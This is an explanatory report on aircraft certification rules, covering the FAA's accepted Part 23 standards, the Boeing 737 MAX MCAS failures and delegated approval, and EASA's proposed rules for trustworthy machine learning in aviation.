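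ASTM's stall standard also offers "departure aversion", which is meant to keep an aeroplane from departing from controlled flight. The FAA does not accept this approach for general use, though an applicant may propose parts of it for a particular project. The agency also does not accept a "descent arrest system", a term that appears to include whole-aircraft parachutes, as a way to comply with the stall and spin rule. In 1998, however, it approved the Cirrus SR20 without the usual spin-recovery demonstration, partly because the aircraft carries a parachute.

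The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) accepted ASTM's 2020 guide to analysing electrical loads without specific changes. Eighteen months later, the agency accepted the same edition only with "should" replaced by "must" throughout, which turned the guide's recommendations into requirements for every new applicant that chose the method. The FAA also replaced "extremely improbable" in the charts of a standard on systems and structures with 10⁻⁸ for levels 1 to 3 and 10⁻⁹ for level 4. The limit for the smaller aeroplanes, in levels 1 to 3, is therefore ten times looser than the usual figure for airliners.

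Using the accepted standards remains formally optional. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the FAA's notice as stating that conformity "is voluntary only", and manufacturers may still propose alternatives under section 23.2010.

### Newer technology gets less help

The FAA declined to accept two standards for general use, one on electric propulsion and the other, from 2019, on the electrical systems of electric and hybrid aircraft. Applicants may propose either, but the agency will decide project by project. It heavily rewrote a third standard, on installing rechargeable lithium batteries, and requires applicants to submit video of a test in which the battery overheats uncontrollably.

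The FAA intends the accepted methods for "traditional part 23 airplanes, not for novel designs". This caution is reasonable because a consensus standard records what engineers have learned, and they have had little experience with electric aeroplanes in service. But the reform was supposed to make innovation easier, and manufacturers of novel designs still have to negotiate much of the method for meeting the settled objectives.

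Electra, an American company developing a hybrid-electric aeroplane with nine passenger seats, is an example. *FAA Awards Certification Basis for Electra’s ‘Ultra Short’ Hybrid-Electric Aircraft* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA agreed in July 2026 on the requirements the design must meet. Electra can't simply take the propulsion methods from the November list. The FAA went further in 2022, when it decided to certify winged electric air taxis that take off vertically as a special class of aircraft rather than as Part 23 aeroplanes, although it later borrowed much of Part 23 when writing their requirements.

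### How quickly the methods change

After 2020, the next editions of the index gained acceptance through the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022) and the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024). The full sequence is:

| Edition of F3264 | FAA acceptance | Time since the previous acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 May 2018 | None |
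| 2019 | 22 September 2020 | 28 months |
| 2021 | 11 March 2022 | 18 months |
| 2023 | 29 May 2024 | 27 months |
| 2024 | 20 May 2025 | 12 months |
| 2025 | 18 November 2026 | 18 months |

The FAA accepted each of these editions in the calendar year after ASTM issued it. ASTM dates the latest edition 12 November 2025, so acceptance took almost exactly a year. During the wait, a manufacturer can't assume that the newest edition will satisfy the FAA. The agency automatically accepts editorial corrections and standards that ASTM renews without technical changes, but not technical revisions.

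A new set of methods has arrived about every 20 months on average, compared with the 19 years between DO-178B and DO-178C, and the FAA has amended the underlying rule very little in the process. The format probably helps, since the committee can replace one standard in the index without reopening the other 49. This is good evidence that separating objectives from methods lets a regulator keep methods current for familiar technology, but weaker evidence about whether the revisions were the ones safety most needed.

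Frequent revision also depends on the committee and the regulator finishing on time. Australian Flying's *FAA Administrator accepts MOSAIC standards* (2026) gives an example from light-sport aircraft, a simpler category that also relies on ASTM standards. The FAA published new rules for these aircraft in July 2025, and the design requirements would need new standards from 24 July 2026. The FAA accepted those standards only eight days earlier, on 16 July.

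### Safer aircraft, and who can read the rules

The promised doubling of safety has not shown up in the overall figures. The fatal accident rate in American general aviation is still roughly one per 100,000 flight hours, about what it was shortly before the rewrite. This is a weak test because the new Part 23 applies mainly to new designs, which enter an old fleet slowly, and many newly built aeroplanes still use designs certified under earlier rules. The FAA also raised the required level of safety in only two areas, loss of control and icing. Elsewhere it aimed to preserve the old level, so any further gain has to come from cheaper approval of better equipment.

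Certification times are also hard to judge, because many of the most prominent new projects use electric propulsion and would have needed lengthy negotiation under the old rules too. A fair comparison would need ordinary piston or turbine aeroplanes certified from scratch under each version of Part 23.

The worry about capture has some basis, since the industry that pressed for the rewrite also helps write the compliance methods. But the FAA altered or withheld general acceptance from 18 of the 50 standards in 2026, and several of its changes placed greater demands on manufacturers, so it evidently reviews the standards before accepting them. However, FAA staff also help draft the standards, and the agency's corrections can't reveal a hazard that both it and the committee overlooked.

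Outsiders who want to check have to pay for the documents. The 2025 edition of the index costs $80, and if each of the 50 standards on the FAA's list costs about the same, buying them all would add about $4,000. An aircraft manufacturer can easily afford that, but it is an obstacle for a pilot, an academic or a small start-up. ASTM has, however, let people read at least one edition of the index free online.

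When a US agency incorporates a private standard into a regulation, the text must be reasonably available to those it affects. In a case brought by ASTM, a federal appeals court also held in 2023 that a non-profit could post incorporated standards for non-commercial use. These protections may not apply to the Part 23 standards, because the FAA accepts them by notice and does not incorporate them. Acceptance by notice lets the agency revise its methods quickly, but it may also make them harder for the public to access.

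## The Boeing 737 MAX: failures in assumptions and delegated approval

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. On both flights, false readings from one sensor led flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

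The version of section 25.1309 then in force, read with its guidance, prohibited a function that could crash an aircraft because of one faulty sensor, but Boeing had rated the malfunction as much less serious. The top-level rule was sound, but there were errors in the guidance, the hazard assessment and the arrangements for checking both.

### What the software did

The MAX is the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous 737 and sit further forward and higher on the wing. Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to raise the nose at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes as a way to keep the handling consistent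 with earlier 737s.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. If a sensor reported too high an angle of attack, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds later. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

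*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, describes both flights. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the final few. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They landed safely after cutting electrical power to the stabiliser, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

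The Ethiopian crew also appear to have cut the power, but the stabiliser was already in a nose-down position and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest they had restored the power by about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated again.

### How one word set the depth of analysis

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". This rating reduced the proof required and allowed a probability ten thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures. It also let Boeing rely on one sensor, since the guidance against single failures mattered most for failures that could destroy the aircraft.

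Boeing did rate the malfunction one step higher, as "hazardous", for less usual flight conditions. The permitted probability there was 10⁻⁷. Boeing assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions and multiplied it by the chance that the system would fail:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system itself could therefore fail about once in 10,000 hours and still appear to meet a limit of once in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international panel, criticised this step. It said that the FAA had published the 1 in 1,000 figure to help choose test flights, and that using it to show compliance with section 25.1309 was not standard industry practice.

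The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement, act at once and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that accompanied the real failure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

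### The four-second pilot

Some of these assumptions came from the FAA. Its guidance told test pilots to wait before correcting a malfunction, often one second for recognition and three more for reaction. Manufacturers came to use the four-second total to predict how quickly an airline pilot would respond correctly. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27° per second, so under this assumption MCAS would move it only 1.08° (0.27 × 4) before the pilot intervened. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that without difficulty.

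The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these times. It traced the three-second figure back to at least a 1968 circular on autopilots, written when crews watched the equipment more closely. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots. A 2013 study involving NASA researchers had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Yet the guidance required manufacturers to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second.

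Dana Schulze of the NTSB told reporters that Boeing's assumption was one "that's permitted under the regulations" (Claims Journal, 2019). A firm could therefore use an accepted method and still reach a badly wrong result. But Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

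The FAA could have changed its guidance on pilot response without amending a regulation. In 2002, ten years before Boeing applied to certify the MAX, a joint study with industry had recommended better ways of checking assumptions about pilot response. The Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay in revising section 25.1309 and its circular let applicants use "geriatric guidance" for their safety assessments. In both cases, the law left the method flexible, but it became rigid because nobody revised it.

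### A redesign that the paperwork did not follow

MCAS was originally meant for high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised its maximum movement per activation from 0.6° to 2.5°. Boeing also removed the requirement for a high g-force, which left the angle-of-attack reading as the main trigger.

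Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing reassessed the function after this change. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator and Boeing kept the rating. The House committee says Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse how single or multiple failures could affect it. Both accounts can be true if the reassessment covered only the pilots' response. Boeing evidently reassessed how severe an activation would be without reassessing how easily a faulty sensor could cause one.

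The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated either its certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment it gave the FAA to describe MCAS's low-speed function. The description of MCAS was scattered across revisions of documents written for the previous 737. FAA engineers received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design.

Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told its investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had not heard about the 10-second test either.

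### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Under delegation, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff make compliance findings on the regulator's behalf. The FAA had used individual designees from industry for decades. Since 2009 Boeing had held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the company selected and managed the employees who did this work. Boeing paid these authorised representatives, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

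On the MAX, the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, and it delegated more later. It first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. For example, FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have questioned the new use of the stabiliser, and might have discovered that it could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

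Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 of those were engineers, with two technical staff assigned to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to certification. The office had to supervise Boeing's representatives and also make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

Raising concerns was also difficult for the representatives, who generally had to try to resolve a problem inside Boeing's organisation before involving FAA specialists. In June 2016, after a test flight, one of them raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

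Two surveys give some idea of how common pressure was. The House committee obtained both:

| Survey | Result among those who responded |
|---|---|
| Boeing's authorised representatives, 2016 | 39% perceived "undue pressure" |
| | 29% worried about consequences if they reported it |
| FAA aviation safety staff, draft of February 2020 | 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed |
| | 43% believed that the FAA delegated too much to industry |
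| | 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why staff do not report problems |

Boeing's survey is probably the better evidence, because the company conducted it for internal use while certification was under way. FAA staff answered theirs after the two crashes, so hindsight may have influenced their answers. Neither survey shows that a particular finding was wrong. But delegated approval relies on representatives being willing to report bad news, and more than a quarter of those who answered Boeing's survey feared consequences if they reported pressure.

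### A new aircraft with old requirements

The MAX's certification basis mixed requirements from 1967 with later ones, which the FAA's changed product rule allows. When a manufacturer modifies a certified design, the changed parts and any parts they affect must normally meet current requirements. The manufacturer can keep an older requirement if a part is unaffected, or if meeting the current one would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous model, and the FAA ruled that the MAX was a significant change overall. The approved basis still included exceptions to about 40 regulations.

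There are good reasons for such a rule. Replacing a system that has a long safety record can introduce new mistakes, and pilots who fly several versions of an aircraft benefit when the cockpits are alike. Without the rule, manufacturers might put off useful improvements, since fitting a better engine could require them to redesign unrelated parts of the aircraft.

One exception concerned crew alerts. New Boeing designs since 1982 have had a central display that shows faults and helps pilots decide which to address first. Boeing told the FAA that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical. In an internal presentation from June 2012, Boeing had discussed how to structure its "cost story" for this request and warned that a new system would significantly affect pilot training. The FAA accepted the argument, and the 737 remained the only Boeing airliner line without the display. Some experts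 believe the display might have reduced the confusion on the two flights.

Boeing had not changed the sensor that triggered MCAS from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect how it worked, so the rule did not require a fresh assessment. But MCAS had made the consequences of a false reading much worse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change". It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the existing rule, which dealt adequately with separate changes but not with their cumulative effects.

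It is disputed whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would have prevented the crashes. A wide range of experts told a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation that it would not have brought more scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate. The House committee thought a new certificate might have helped reveal the risks. It would probably have helped somewhat, because it would have required the modern alerting system and a reassessment of the old sensor. However, it would not have corrected the four-second assumption, which the FAA's guidance also allowed for new designs.

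This is a different kind of rigidity from the slow revision of section 25.1309. The FAA had already updated the alerting rule, but a derivative aircraft could avoid the update. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the MAX similar to the previous model. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from that model. With 200 firm orders and 191 options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

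### Capture, too few experts, or concealment

The House committee blamed poor oversight on "regulatory capture". It documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In the FAA's staff survey, many respondents believed that senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and that Republican members called it "partisan". The report's documents and interviews are still valuable evidence, even for readers who dispute its conclusions.

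The evidence that capture affected MCAS itself is mostly indirect. The lightning dispute concerned another aircraft. FAA engineers did not know enough about the redesigned MCAS to object to its dangers, so their managers could hardly have overruled them. Capture may better explain why the agency delegated so much. Congress also pushed the FAA to delegate more, through an aviation law that took effect in October 2018, weeks before the first crash.

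The evidence for a shortage of expertise is stronger. Besides the staffing figures, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. Nobody designed human factors tests for MCAS, because Boeing had not identified it as subject to the newer rule on cockpit equipment. However, more engineers might still have missed MCAS, because Boeing had scattered its description across many documents. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel faulted both Boeing, for withholding key information, and the FAA, for lacking the expertise to understand the system.

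There is direct evidence of concealment. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed to this. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a settlement with the Department of Justice in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

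Concealment does not explain everything, though. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", because Boeing had briefed some FAA staff. The House investigators acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share the test result. Teal's ignorance of basic facts about MCAS suggests that communication within Boeing was also poor.

Boeing's concealment is therefore the best-supported explanation for what the FAA did not know about MCAS. The agency did not find out for itself because it was thinly staffed and delegated broadly. Regulatory capture is a plausible reason for both conditions, but the MAX record alone does not prove it.

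### Why regulators delegate anyway

The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised how the FAA supervised Boeing but did not oppose delegation. Most aviation authorities delegate, partly because manufacturers employ specialists regulators would struggle to recruit. The reviewers thought even extensive delegation did not have to compromise safety if the regulator stayed closely involved.

The other main argument for delegation is workload. An airliner project generates an enormous number of documents, many on routine matters such as seats and wiring. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the delegated work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency was defending its own system when it gave this estimate, but even half that many new employees would have been a very large expansion.

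Defenders of delegation can also cite the safety record. When the panel reported, the worldwide five-year average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years. That record makes it hard to argue that manufacturers' staff routinely approve dangerous designs. It is weaker evidence about new functions with unfamiliar failure modes, which make up a small part of all findings and are where a regulator most needs its own view.

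### The 2020 reform and delegation since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed several of the conditions that had failed on the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features of large aircraft until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.
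- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's delegated unit, and supervisors who interfere with members' work face civil penalties.

The Act also directed the FAA to work with foreign regulators on revising the changed product rule.

Most of these provisions concern who must be told about a design and who must check it. Congress was more specific about crew alerts, barring the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were still uncertified that month, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other protections, including another source of angle-of-attack data. Because the technical requirement was in a statute, Congress had to pass another statute to adjust it within two years.

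An expert panel that the Act created found in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed one of its members to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

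Later that month, the FAA again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had taken over this task from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production.

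Boeing never lost its general authority to make findings on new designs. The FAA renewed the company's ODA for three years from June 2025.

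## Europe's proposed aviation rules for trustworthy AI

MCAS did what Boeing's engineers had specified, but a machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers have no complete written specification to check it against. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for such systems in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. An NPA is a consultation draft, so the details could still change.

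EASA presents the draft as a response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety while making it easier to introduce AI in aviation.

### From the AI Act to the aviation statute

The AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those that are safety components of products that need third-party approval under certain EU laws. Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

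Those articles don't apply directly to aircraft manufacturers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that only a few of the Act's provisions cover high-risk AI in aviation products. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 "into account" when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. The Act therefore sets an objective for aviation rulemakers, who decide what firms must show.

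Article 108 originally covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, covering pilots, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Both sets of changes have applied since 27 July 2026, although the Omnibus postponed the Act's own high-risk requirements until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

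A duty to take requirements into account is fairly weak. The Omnibus is stricter about machinery. It requires the Commission to adopt AI requirements for machinery that ensure the AI Act's requirements are "reflected", and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation has no such deadline. The looser wording lets EASA adapt the requirements to an approval system that already works well, but a manufacturer can't tell from the AI Act alone what it will eventually have to prove.

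### A specification that binds nobody yet

EASA is drafting the rules under a project numbered RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts:

1. a general framework that responds to the AI Act
2. acceptable means of compliance and guidance material for that framework
3. changes to the rules for the fields named in Article 108
4. changes to the rules for other fields, such as aerodromes.

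The Omnibus has since blurred the line between the last two parts, because the Commission now has the same duty for aerodromes.

NPA 2025-07 covers the first two. According to EASA's list of consultations, it has two parts. Part A is an explanatory note, and Part B contains the detailed specifications (DS.AI) with their AMC and guidance material. A detailed specification states what an organisation or system must achieve.

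EASA's Executive Director can issue the specifications, the AMC and the guidance by decision, so even a final DS.AI would not bind a manufacturer until a binding rule referred to it or EASA put it in a design's certification basis. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says that a second NPA will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks, from aircraft design to ground handling, that EASA may have to amend.

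The current draft does not specify how the binding rules will link to DS.AI, which will largely determine how flexible the arrangement is. If the rules refer to DS.AI, EASA can update the technical text for every field at once by decision. If they copy its details, each update will need a Commission act, perhaps several.

### How much authority the system has

EASA classifies AI by how the system and its user share the work. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four broad levels. Levels 1 and above each have two sublevels, which Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez sets out in Halldale. The table adds simple examples, some from *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of the proposal by the drone website 120magl.

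| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | A clearer weather radar picture |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Suggesting a better route |
| 2A | Takes decisions or actions that a person directs and supervises | Adjusting the autopilot |
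| 2B | Shares a task with a person, under that person's oversight | Handling several air traffic tasks with a controller |
| 3A | Decides and acts, though a person can override it | A drone whose remote operator can intervene |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A drone that flies without any operator |

EASA calls level 1 assistance, level 2 human-AI teaming and level 3 advanced automation. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2.

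The level measures authority, and EASA assesses possible harm separately. A level 1 system can still be dangerous if people rely on it when it is wrong. According to 120magl, the proposal sorts hazards into five classes, from fatalities to no effect, and combines the class with likelihood to set an "assurance level". This level determines how much evidence the developer must supply. The most demanding likelihood is again "extremely improbable".

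Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots is a warning especially for levels 1 and 2, because both depend on a person to notice and correct errors. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators check whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Its human factors requirements therefore cover training, alerts, override and recovery.

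### One requirement, from the Act to a runway camera

A camera system could find the runway during an approach and outline it on the pilots' display. Waller's 2025 presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual landing among the practical uses of machine learning in aviation. The pilots would still fly the aircraft, so this system would be level 1. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for convenience or performance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people, as a wrong runway outline close to the ground could.

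Article 10 of the AI Act sets the relevant requirements for data. Under its current wording, a developer that trains a model must use training, validation and testing data sets "that meet the quality criteria" in the rest of the article. Among other things, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Article 10 does not specify a number of images or a maximum error rate.

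EASA explains in Halldale that, under its proposal, organisations will have to define the conditions in which each AI system is to operate and ensure that their data accurately represent those conditions. They will also need to trace where the data came from, keep the data sets independent of each other, control quality and label the data where necessary.

For the machine learning part of the system, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For the runway camera, it might include paved runways, distances of up to five kilometres, and daylight or dusk, but not fog. The manufacturer has to show that the model works throughout this domain and that the system recognises when the aircraft has left it. Without a defined domain, nobody could judge whether the training data were representative, because they would not know which conditions the data should cover.

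The method comes from "learning assurance", planned checks on data, training and testing that give confidence in a component whose logic nobody can trace line by line. EASA developed the idea in its concept papers, which are non-binding guidance, and based the proposal on the second of them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe its main steps. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. For the runway camera, the steps would work roughly like this:

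1. The manufacturer sets requirements for the images, such as completeness and correct labels, and checks that the images meet them.
2. Engineers train the model on the ground. They keep records that let them trace the finished model back to its data and training run.
3. They measure its performance on separate images that it has not learned from.
4. They calculate a limit on how much worse it could perform on new images, which EASA calls a generalisation bound.
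5. They show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.

DO-178C's measures of how thoroughly tests exercise the code would reveal little about a neural network. Every input exercises all the artificial neurons to some degree, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. For example, a model could meet the coverage requirement with a single photograph of a runway.

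In the fourth step, if a model makes no errors on *n* independent test images, and new images come from the same range of conditions, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. With 12,000 images, that limit is 0.025%, or one error in 4,000.

But suppose the domain has four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, three runway surfaces and five bands of distance. That makes 240 combinations, with an average of 50 images each. For any one combination, 50 correct answers show only that the error rate is below about 6%. A data set that matches ordinary traffic may also contain almost no images of a snowy airfield at dusk, so engineers need data that are complete as well as representative. Successive frames from the same approach look nearly alike, so they add much less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

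The manufacturer would have to test the model on three billion independent images without a single mistake to demonstrate an error rate below one in a billion this way. An error on one image need not cause a catastrophic failure, since other equipment or the pilots may catch it. Still, statistical testing of the model alone can't support the most demanding safety claims, and it couldn't for conventional software either.

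The full route from the Act to the method has five layers:

| Layer | For the runway camera | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Data must be good enough for the system's purpose | The Commission must take it into account |
| Aviation regulations | The second proposal is to supply the link | Will bind manufacturers |
| Detailed specification | The data must represent the defined operating conditions | None until a binding rule or a certification basis includes it |
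| AMC | Checks on the images, independent tests and other learning assurance, if EASA keeps the approach of its concept paper | Optional |
| Guidance material | Explanation of the terms and reasons | None |

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Werner (2026) argues that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a particular neural network. For example, a developer might know that the aircraft will land at dusk but not know which variations in brightness the training images must include. ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is supposed to supply more of this detail.

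### Explanations and ethics

Article 13 of the AI Act requires transparency, which EASA translates partly into "explainability". Engineers and certification officials need enough technical information to investigate a model's behaviour. Pilots need much less information, but it has to reach them at the right moment. A clear signal that the runway camera's picture is unreliable would probably help a crew more than an account of how the network processed it.

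Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight into a model's logic isn't possible, so the framework does not require anyone to understand a network completely. For example, a manufacturer might add a conventional position check that removes the runway outline when the two disagree.

Ethics is a newer subject for aircraft certification. Waller lists objectives on personal data, unfair bias, environmental and social effects, and the loss of human skills, and connects them to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Most of these objectives matter little for a runway camera but more for software that grades trainee pilots, another use Waller lists, because biased data could damage careers without making any flight less safe. EASA has moved over-reliance on AI from ethics to human factors, which makes sense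 because over-reliance is also a safety problem.

### What the proposal leaves out

Halldale quotes EASA as saying it has deliberately limited how critical AI systems may be at first. The concept paper excluded machine learning from components at levels A and B, the two most demanding levels of design assurance. According to 120magl, the proposal excludes systems with the potential for catastrophic failure. If that summary is complete, EASA has become slightly more permissive, since level B corresponds to hazardous rather than catastrophic failures. The concept paper also did not allow developers to be less rigorous merely because the machine learning component was a small part of a larger system.

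The proposal does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. A developer may retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change process, while the operator monitors for declining performance. This restriction is probably the easiest to defend, because if a model changed after every flight, the evidence for its approval would apply only to an earlier version.

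The proposal is also limited to certain AI techniques. According to EASA's announcement, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels. EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based AI, hybrid systems and generative AI for later. The first proposal therefore doesn't cover most of what frontier AI companies build.

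These exclusions let EASA regulate the cases it understands before it understands the harder ones, but they limit what the proposal can show about layered rules. A camera model with a fixed task and a defined operating domain is much easier to assess than a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of tasks.

Manufacturers may be able to gather some of the missing evidence before approval. The Omnibus lets member states permit tests of AI-enabled aviation products in real-world conditions, under a plan that the developer and the authority agree on. Aviation law still applies to these tests.

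### Guidance that runs ahead of the rules

EASA published guidance well before it proposed rules. Its first concept paper covered level 1 machine learning. The second, Issue 2 of March 2024, refined that guidance and added level 2. Its 283 pages include provisions on organisations and the competence of their staff. The formal proposal builds on Issue 2 and came 20 months later.

EASA published proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, before it had answered the comments on the formal proposal. According to EASA (2026), the paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge or rules. It also explores level 3, including operations in which the user is elsewhere or not involved. Comments were due by 12 August. An essay on the website mefby quotes EASA's caveat that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive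 or detailed guidance".

Despite that caveat, a concept paper can have practical force. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes how the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied under this arrangement, and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. An exploratory paper can therefore become part of one firm's legal requirements before anyone has adopted a general rule.

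The guidance has spread beyond the EU in the same way. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to Issue 1 of EASA's concept paper, although Britain has left the EU's aviation system. British applicants therefore have a reason to study Issue 1, even though EASA has since revised it.

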